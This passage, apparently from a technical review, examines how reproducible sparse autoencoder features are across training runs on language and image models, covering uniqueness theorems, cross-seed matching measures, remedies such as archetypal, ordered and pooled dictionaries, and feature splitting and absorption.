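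With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for every latent, the products $w_i \cdot d_j$ with $i \neq j$ have a root-mean-square value of at least 0.033. If 40 features are active at strength 1 with random signs, the unavoidable interference on a typical score is at least $\sqrt{39} \times 0.033 \approx 0.2$, a fifth of a feature's strength. If the encoder recovers every code only to within $\eta$, two codes of the same vector can differ by up to $2\eta$, so the spark condition holds only approximately.

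An encoder that applies one formula to every input is called *amortized*, because it learns the formula once in training, while sparse coding runs a new search for each vector. The *amortization gap* is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best codes under the same dictionary. Choi and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, where about 60 features were active at a time, with positive strengths. A TopK SAE learned the dictionary almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true atoms, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true codes. Keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for each vector's code separately raised the correlation to 0.95. The same change raised a ReLU SAE's correlation from 0.83 to 0.98.

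Better codes can't make up for a bad dictionary, however. With 9,216 features, the TopK dictionary's average cosine to the true atoms was only 0.23, and its codes' correlation stayed at 0.05 after the same procedure.

In an example from Cui and colleagues, the encoder makes two kinds of error. All three arrows are present, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and an encoder whose rows are the arrows returns (0.3, 0, 0). No method could recover the original strengths from the vector, because it also equals $0.4d_1 + 0.2d_2$. A search over non-negative codes with at most two active arrows would find (0.4, 0.2, 0), but the encoder returns zero for the second arrow. Only this second error belongs to the amortization gap.

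### One dictionary, two sets of codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different latents, by constructing a dictionary that allows it. For $k = 2$, take two perpendicular atoms $e_1$ and $e_2$ and add two more in the same plane:

$$b_1 = \frac{2e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt5}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{e_1 + 2e_2}{\sqrt5}.$$

Then $e_1 + e_2$ also equals $\frac{\sqrt5}{3}(b_1 + b_2)$. One encoder can always use the first pair of atoms and another the second pair. Both change smoothly with the input and give the same reconstruction of every vector, but they never activate the same latent. For larger $k$, the construction places this plane inside a $k$-dimensional space that contains all the atoms. For any SAE with that dictionary, if some reconstruction has a component in the plane, there is another SAE with the same atoms and an equally good reconstruction but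 different active latents.

Such a dictionary violates the spark condition as badly as possible, and with $k = 40$ it could represent only 40 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. The theorem shows that measuring agreement between dictionaries is not enough to rule out this problem, but because the dictionary is so extreme, it doesn't show that real SAEs have the problem.

The restricted isometry property would rule it out, but checking every set of $2k$ atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues replace this property with an *approximate restricted isometry property*. They combine the supports of the SAE's codes for two observed vectors into one set $S$ and require the same inequality, with its constant $\delta$, only for codes whose atoms all belong to $S$. The inequality therefore doesn't have to hold for combinations of atoms that never arise from the data.

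To measure how far a dictionary is from this ideal, they average the squared deviations from 1 of the eigenvalues of the table of inner products. For atoms of length 1, this equals

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i, j \in S \\ i \ne j}} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 ,$$

so it is low when atoms that are active together are nearly orthogonal. In practice, they take the $2k$ latents with the largest scores on a single input as $S$, which tends to pick out atoms that overlap.

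For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 79/768 = 0.10. The TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had $\mathcal{R}$ = 0.18, and adding $\mathcal{R}$ to the loss of an SAE with signed latents lowered it to 0.11, close to the random level. But $\mathcal{R}$ is an average, and the theorem requires a bound on the worst case. At 0.11, the squared deviations of the 80 eigenvalues from 1 add up to about 9, and one exact linear dependence among the atoms would contribute only 1. A low $\mathcal{R}$ therefore makes the isometry condition more plausible but does not prove it.

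### Which features occur together

Under the isometry condition, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if their errors are small and the codes are varied enough. Enough variety requires that, for each atom, two observed supports share only that atom. It also requires that, for each support, the strengths vary in all $k$ dimensions, so that the codes fill a region of positive volume.

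The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. It takes $k$ varied vectors that share one support in the first SAE and one support in the second. Since both SAEs rebuild these vectors to within $\varepsilon$, the two $k$-dimensional subspaces nearly coincide. Intersecting two such subspaces isolates one atom, and the matched atoms of the two dictionaries are then at most

$$2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

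apart, up to sign. Here $\alpha$ depends only on $\delta$, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the $k$ codes are. The difference between the SAEs' codes has a similar bound, and both bounds go to zero with $\varepsilon$.

The supports here are those of the trained SAE, so a researcher can look for them, unlike the list of codes in Song and colleagues' argument. Features that form a hierarchy can violate the condition. If the latent for "golden retriever" is active only when the latent for "dog" is, any two supports that contain the "golden retriever" latent also contain the "dog" latent, and the theorem doesn't apply. Absorption, in which the "dog" latent stays off for golden retrievers, would remove this obstacle but make the "dog" latent misleading.

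The limit on the error is far stricter. With $k = 40$ and vectors of length 1, the theorem allows errors of at most about 0.013, even if every other constant takes its most favorable value. The typical error on Pythia-160M was about 30 times this limit. The value of $\zeta$ that the proof constructs is also below $10^{-30}$ at this sparsity, so the theorem in effect describes only what happens as the error approaches zero.

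After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the main part of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original variety condition was too weak. It guaranteed $k$ varied codes for each support in the first SAE, but the vectors with those codes could have different supports in the second. The positive-volume condition fixes this because the second SAE has only finitely many supports, so at least one must cover a substantial part of the region. They argued this last step on paper, not in Lean.

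### Tests on artificial data and Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, each added on top of the previous ones. *Signed latents* keep the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The *isometry penalty* adds $\mathcal{R}$ to the loss. The *multistep encoder* computes the code in five rounds, each using a learned matrix and the previous code to correct the scores for interference.

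The artificial data had 768 dimensions and 4,096 independent random atoms, with 40 active at a time. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| SAE | Artificial: squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
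|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + signed latents | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| + multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full set of changes raised dictionary similarity from 0.61 to 0.999. Much of the gain arose because the true codes had both positive and negative values, so a TopK SAE needed two latents for each feature and had only enough for half the features. On Choi and colleagues' data, which had only positive strengths, an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 3,072 features well.

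With signed latents alone, the dictionaries agreed well, but the code overlap was only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoder and computed codes from the same dictionaries with a greedy search, the overlap rose to 0.91, so the encoder was causing the low overlap. Replacing it with the multistep encoder fixed the problem, even though the multistep encoder's typical error of about 0.03 was still above the theorem's limit. The limit is therefore much stricter than necessary for these data.

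On Pythia-160M, signed latents again helped, raising dictionary similarity from 0.81 to 0.87. The multistep encoder had the opposite effect from before. It gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions, but dictionary similarity fell to 0.80 and code overlap to 0.38, both slightly worse than plain TopK. The greedy search didn't help either, since its codes overlapped less than the encoder's own for all four versions.

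The multistep encoder can represent everything the one-step encoder can, because setting its correction matrix to zero gives the one-step encoder. Its lower error shows that training used the extra freedom. But separate runs differed more from each other, so they must have found different solutions with low error. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is mainly optimization, not the encoder's expressiveness.

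That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Even the best version leaves errors about 38 per cent as long as the vectors, and at that level many different dictionaries may fit almost equally well. If so, the training objective would barely favour any one of them, even with perfect optimization. Nelson and colleagues also note that their SAEs may be too small to represent the data.

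### Spurious minima

Training can get stuck even when a perfect solution exists. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features that never occur together, and an SAE with two latents of which only one may be active at a time. The first latent activates with strength 1 on both features and has the decoder direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The second never activates. The SAE then reconstructs each feature as the average of the two, for a total squared error of 1, although the true dictionary has an error of 0.

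After a small change to the weights, the first latent still has the higher score on both features, so the second stays off and its weights have no effect on the loss. One latent can produce only multiples of one direction, and no single direction can reconstruct two perpendicular features with a total error below 1, so gradient descent cannot escape this solution.

Tang and colleagues also prove that this kind of configuration is common. For any division of the features among the latents that some encoder can produce, if at least one latent responds to several features, there is a *partial minimum* with that division and a positive loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss while the division stays the same. Changing both together might still lower it, so a partial minimum isn't necessarily a trap. The theorem assumes that features almost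 always appear one at a time, and it doesn't establish how often training ends in such a state.

There is some evidence that SAEs trained on real models can miss the global minimum of their loss. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that *resampling*, which gives dead latents new weights during training, led to a lower final loss. The run without resampling had therefore not reached the global minimum, and the resampled run may not have reached it either.

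In Choi and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the similarity between runs depended heavily on the details of training. They first removed the encoder and solved for each vector's code during training, using an L1 penalty to keep the codes sparse. Removing the encoder should have closed the amortization gap, but 9,767 of the 12,288 latents died and the dictionary similarity between runs was only 0.29. When they kept the atoms that the search had selected but re-estimated their strengths without the penalty, no latents died and the similarity rose to 0.84. However, about a quarter of the latents were then near-duplicates of others. Adding a penalty on similar atoms that are active together removed the near-duplicates and lowered the similarity slightly, to 0.81.

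## What retraining a sparse autoencoder shows

Researchers can measure how much SAEs trained on real activations vary between runs, which the uniqueness theorems don't determine. They train two SAEs with the same language model, data and settings but different seeds, then compare the dictionaries. The result gives a baseline for comparing models. If half of an SAE's latents have no counterpart in a second run on the same model, then about half would have no counterpart in an SAE trained on a different model, even if that model were an exact copy of the first.

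### Latents shared by two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on several language models. Each run started from different random weights but used the same tokens in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one to one in the way that maximized total cosine similarity. They did this twice, once with the decoder directions and once with the rows of the encoder matrix. A latent counts as *shared* if it has the same partner in both pairings and the cosine is at least 0.7 in both.

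Only 30 per cent of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. The cosine similarities between matched latents fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of poor matches. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbor instead of a one-to-one partner hardly changed the result.

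Paulo and Belrose then compared nine runs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, independently, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share found in only one run fell slowly with more runs, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never reappear.

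Some of the latents without a counterpart had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find, although latents that appeared in more runs had better labels on average.

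### The mean cosine between matched atoms

Song and colleagues use a measure without a threshold, the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with atoms $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ of length 1, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}\right| ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Despite its name, it is an average of cosines, and it ignores the encoder. Nelson and colleagues used the same measure for dictionary similarity.

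Song and colleagues trained SAEs on the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 with 16,384 latents at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and 0.79 with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so these figures describe SAEs tuned for consistency.

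Latents that are active more often match their partners much more closely, a difference the average does not show. On Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The 33 most common, active on more than 2.6 per cent of tokens, had a mean of 0.96. Song and colleagues warn that features for low-resource languages or infrequent behaviors may therefore be less consistent, so an analysis that keeps only the consistent latents could overlook them.

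Pairs with higher cosines also got more similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model label both latents in a pair and rate the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

Song and colleagues' artificial data suggest two reasons why runs disagree. The first is excess width. SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features matched the true features (0.95) better than they matched each other (0.77). When Song and colleagues ranked those latents by similarity to their matched true features, the similarity stayed high well beyond the 80th latent, so the SAEs had learned near-duplicates of many features.

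The second reason is that the SAE is too narrow. With 80 latents for 800 true features in 20 dimensions, the SAEs had a mean cosine of 0.74 with the true features and 0.62 with each other. Even these figures overstate how well the SAEs did, because in so few dimensions random atoms would already have a mean cosine of about two thirds with the true features.

Both problems could occur in the same SAE. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten groups of unequal frequency and found that the number of latents for each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.34. A group twice as common as another therefore got about 2.5 times as many latents. In a larger SAE, common features could each have several near-duplicate latents while many rare features had no latent of their own.

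### How often each latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the reproducibility of individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. Again, only the initial weights differed. For a latent with decoder direction $d_i$ in one run, they estimated the *reappearance probability* as the fraction of the other 95 runs that contain a similar direction:

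$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \; d_i \cdot d^{(r)}_j \ge 0.7\right].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if run $r$ has an atom whose cosine with $d_i$ is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The mean of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They found that 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The other 38 per cent must have reappeared in roughly 60 per cent of runs on average to give a mean of 0.75. The paper also reports 45 per cent stable and 8 per cent unstable for the same layer and width, so the exact split is uncertain.

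Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it leveled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

To test whether SAE training would produce this much agreement on any network, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the agreement on the trained model depends largely on what that model has learned. Automatic labels did not distinguish the two models, because latents from the random model could also get high-scoring labels.

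The stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. Labels for unstable latents typically describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those for stable latents typically describe phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, OpenAI's GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

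#### How much unstable latents matter

To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of each to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures.

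At those average frequencies, the unstable group lost about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable group, so rarity alone doesn't explain its smaller effect. But the test averages over ordinary text and randomly chosen latents, so it can't rule out that a particular unstable latent has a large effect on the few tokens where it is active.

#### Reproducible subspaces

An unstable latent could be missing from another run because that run represents the same part of the activation space with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by finding the directions along which one run's unstable atoms vary most. The subspace spanned by these directions captured the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as it did those of the original run, so the runs share the subspace but not the individual atoms.

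However, the subspace is large. The unstable atoms are spread over about 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by *effective rank*, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable atoms. A random direction would have about 65 per cent of its squared length in any 500-dimensional subspace, so knowing the subspace gives little information about any individual latent.

An artificial example shows more clearly how a reproducible subspace can contain irreproducible atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional data from 100 features, 80 with generic directions and 20 in a single plane. Separate SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. We would expect this from the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so mixtures of the 20 features have many equally sparse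 codes.

The example shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real SAE arises this way. Some concepts may also occupy a curved region that no small set of atoms describes uniquely.

### Why the figures differ

The headline results range from 30 per cent to about 0.8, but they measure different quantities on different SAEs:

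| Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP layer | 131,072 | Share with the same partner and cosine ≥ 0.7 in both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, MLP layer | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean absolute decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 65,536 | Same | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean share of other runs with a decoder cosine ≥ 0.7 | 0.75 |

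A mean cosine doesn't determine the share of pairs above a threshold. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. If a third of the pairs were identical and the rest had cosines just below 0.7, the mean would still be 0.80, but only a third would pass. A PW-MCC of 0.80 is therefore compatible with any share from one third to 100 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied TopK SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and with the same width, as those of Song and colleagues. They found that 48 per cent of latents were stable and 2 per cent were unstable, which is consistent with a mean cosine of 0.79.

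Paulo and Belrose's figures are lower partly because their criterion also requires the encoders to agree. They also used wider SAEs, and on Pythia-160M the overlap fell as the number of latents increased. But greater width doesn't always reduce overlap. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2. Raising the number of active latents per token reduced agreement in both groups' experiments.

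The results for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty conflict more seriously. Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, these SAEs agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with 81 per cent of ReLU latents stable and 0.3 per cent unstable at about 62 active latents per token. But Song and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs agreed less than TopK SAEs, with a PW-MCC of 0.47 on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B.

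Dead latents are probably part of the explanation. Many of the ReLU latents in Song and colleagues' experiment were almost never active and had cosines close to zero with their partners, which pulled down the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that can revive dead latents. The models also differed, and none of these experiments isolates the cause.

Researchers also disagree about whether a new seed should change the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both. Dictionaries that start from the same initial weights can look alike for reasons unrelated to the language model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

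All these measures compare weights, not what the latents do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed latents and their matched partners from image models and compared the effects on the output. The effects were similar for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. Two latents can have nearly the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image.

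### A useful decomposition or an attainable standard

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute this to the loss function, which has many local optima, and note that wider SAEs seem to diverge instead of converging. In their view, there are many useful ways to divide the space into categories, and each category can be divided further.

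Song and colleagues respond that suitable methods can achieve high consistency, even if they can't achieve perfect agreement on every feature. They argue that a useful decomposition is more valuable to science when its parts are stable, because a circuit built from latents that change between runs is hard to validate. They want researchers to report PW-MCC routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity.

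The experiments count against the extreme version of each view. About half of SAE latents reappear in almost every run on GPT-2, and these recurring latents disappear when the model's weights are random. This would not happen if latents were merely a convenient way to divide the space. But a PW-MCC of 0.8 is compatible with many poor matches, especially among rare latents, and some latents remained unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

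Perfect agreement between runs would not refute Paulo and Belrose either, because an L1 penalty or too low a limit on active latents can favor the same wrong dictionary in every run. The high stability of ReLU SAEs could therefore reflect a consistent bias. Song and colleagues themselves caution that consistency does not replace checking that an explanation is faithful to the model.

When comparing models, the reproducibility of the particular latent matters more than the dictionary's average. Suppose a second model represents a feature exactly as the first does. If the latent for that feature has a reappearance probability of 0.98, an SAE trained on the second model will miss it about 2 per cent of the time, so its absence is good evidence of a real difference between the models. If the probability is 0.3, the SAE will miss it about 70 per cent of the time, so its absence is very weak evidence.

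### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a type of SAE that leaves less freedom, but such SAEs usually reconstruct the activations less well. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the very stable ReLU SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at about the same sparsity. Reducing $k$ from 64 to 32 in TopK SAEs lowered the unstable share from 10 to 5 per cent and the explained variance to 86 per cent. JumpReLU offered a better compromise, with an unstable share of 3 per cent and 88 per cent of the variance explained at 58 active latents.

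#### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the atoms to the data. They first summarize the activation vectors by 32,000 cluster centers, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then require every atom to be close to a weighted average of these centers:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

Here the atoms are the rows of $D$. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets the atoms differ slightly from the averages. On DINOv2, an image model, this constraint raised the mean cosine between runs from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, with almost the same explained variance. The coherence also rose from 0.73 to 0.97, so at least two atoms were nearly parallel.

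*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the improvement to how the comparison was set up. Unlike the ordinary SAEs, the archetypal SAEs began every run with the same decoder, because their atoms start at the cluster centers and the clustering always returns the same centers.

The paper also objects to the cosine itself. If researchers don't subtract the mean from the activation vectors, atoms built from those vectors can share a large component, which raises their cosine even when the rest of each atom is unrelated. For example, two vectors have a cosine of 0.9 if they share a component of length 3 and their remaining components have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to each other.

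There is also little evidence that the method works for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

#### Ordered dictionaries

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) give the latents a fixed order in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. During training, the SAE must reconstruct each vector from only the first $\ell$ latents, for many values of $\ell$, so the most useful features move to the front. They prove that the global minimum has the true atoms in order of frequency if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, the codes are non-negative, and no two features are equally common.

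One-to-one matching already ignores the order of the atoms, so any gain in matched similarity must come from how the new objective changes training. On artificial data with 100 features, the ordered SAE raised the mean cosine between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and the mean cosine with the true features from 0.48 to 0.81.

On Gemma-2-2B, the first latents of ordered SAEs agreed better between runs than those of *Matryoshka* SAEs, which use only a few values of $\ell$, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. Ordered SAEs also need more computation and had slightly higher reconstruction error, and the imposed order may not suit the data.

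Initial weights also mattered in an experiment on Pythia-70M, where ordered SAEs that started from the same seed had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 even when trained on different datasets. Wang, Quach and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their initial values.

#### Pooled dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues combine several runs instead of changing the objective. They collect the atoms from all the runs, drop any atom that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool, and estimate how often each remaining atom reappears. The 16,384 most reproducible atoms become the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens.

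The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. On standard benchmarks, it did slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent (0.673 compared with 0.656) and had more accurate labels (0.850 compared with 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier can detect.

The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to obtain one, although a modest number is enough. The method also discards features that only a few runs find, including any that are rare but real. The brief training made some of the selected latents less reproducible again. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions help reconstruction, so a dictionary restricted to stable atoms may omit part of what the activations contain.

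## Feature splitting and absorption

The retraining experiments compared SAEs of the same width, but width is a choice that affects how finely a dictionary divides the activations. In an early example, a narrow SAE had one latent for base64 text, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. A wider SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text, which is called *feature splitting*. Neither dictionary is wrong, so whether a second model has "the same latent" depends on how finely the two models' dictionaries divide their activations.

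### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any width gives a *canonical* set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a latent lowers the narrow SAE's error, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the narrow SAE.

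Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by direction. A latent is *novel* if its cosine with every atom of the narrow SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a *reconstruction latent*, which has to replace similar latents in the narrow SAE rather than be added to them. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the narrower SAE had cosines of only about 0.3. Some of the 657 might also be missing from a second run at the same width. The count also depends on the cutoff, which Leask and colleagues lowered to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. But adding novel latents generally reduced the error, so the narrower dictionaries were incomplete.

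Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents from the narrow SAE at once, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A narrow SAE can use six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, with two active for each colored shape. A wider SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it passes the 0.7 cutoff for both.

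Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in wide SAEs have parts by training a *meta-SAE* on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own label from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

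However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. A model could also store Einstein as a separate feature whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and Germany, and the meta-SAE would then find much the same parts. The experiment shows that latents share components, but we can't tell from it which level of description the model uses.

### Absorption

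Splitting can also leave a general latent in place but with gaps. Let $a$ and $d$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "animal" and "dog". Every dog is an animal, so a token about a dog has the activation vector $a + d$, and a token about any other animal has the vector $a$. Two dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly:

| Atoms | Code for a dog | Code for another animal | Mean active latents if 30% of animals are dogs |
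|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $d$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.3 |
| $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt2$ | (0, √2) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |

The second dictionary is sparser, but its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. Its average L1 penalty is also lower, at 1.12 versus 1.3. An ordinary encoder with rows $a - d$ and $\sqrt2\,d$ can produce the second dictionary's codes without error.

Uniqueness theorems do not rule this out. If only one latent may be active at a time, the $k = 1$ argument proves that the second dictionary is the only one with two atoms that fits the data, so every successful training run would learn the same "animal" latent, which does not activate on dogs.

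In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and proved that it lowers the SAE's loss when one feature occurs only alongside another. They also trained an SAE on artificial data with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, one latent combined both directions, and the general feature's latent was off wherever the specific feature was present.

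The researchers tested for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value they knew for every token. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent appeared to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", which activated a latent for that specific word instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations. This was about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

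The model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. Ablating the whole latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed that component first and ablated only the rest.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. Ordinary splitting can be harmless. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L, which are easy to find and combine. Absorption is hard to notice, because researchers usually label a latent from the tokens that activate it.

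### When the sparsity limit is too tight

In the "animal" example, the first dictionary needs two active latents for a dog. If only one can be active, it loses either "animal" or "dog" on every dog token, while the merged dictionary still has no error. Too tight a limit on active latents also caused the blending that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, although their features were merely correlated. With five features, two of them active on average, lowering the SAE's average from 2 active latents to 1.8 was enough to cause blending. When two features tended to occur apart, a latent for one could gain a negative component of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain some "minus Harry Potter".

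Too high a limit also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas too low a limit damaged all of them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso corrected the number of active latents during training, SAEs that had started with too many recovered, but those that had started with too few didn't fully recover.

On artificial data, the average absolute cosine between atoms was lowest at the correct sparsity. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200. Near that number, single concepts were also easiest to detect from a few latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Using the same number of active latents for two models doesn't make their dictionaries comparable, since the correct number may differ.

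### Do general latents return at larger widths?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. It assumes that the model has a fixed set of atomic features and proves that SAEs with the right sparsity and a loss close to the minimum recover more of these features as they get wider, starting with the most common. Many latents in a narrow SAE should therefore persist in all wider ones.

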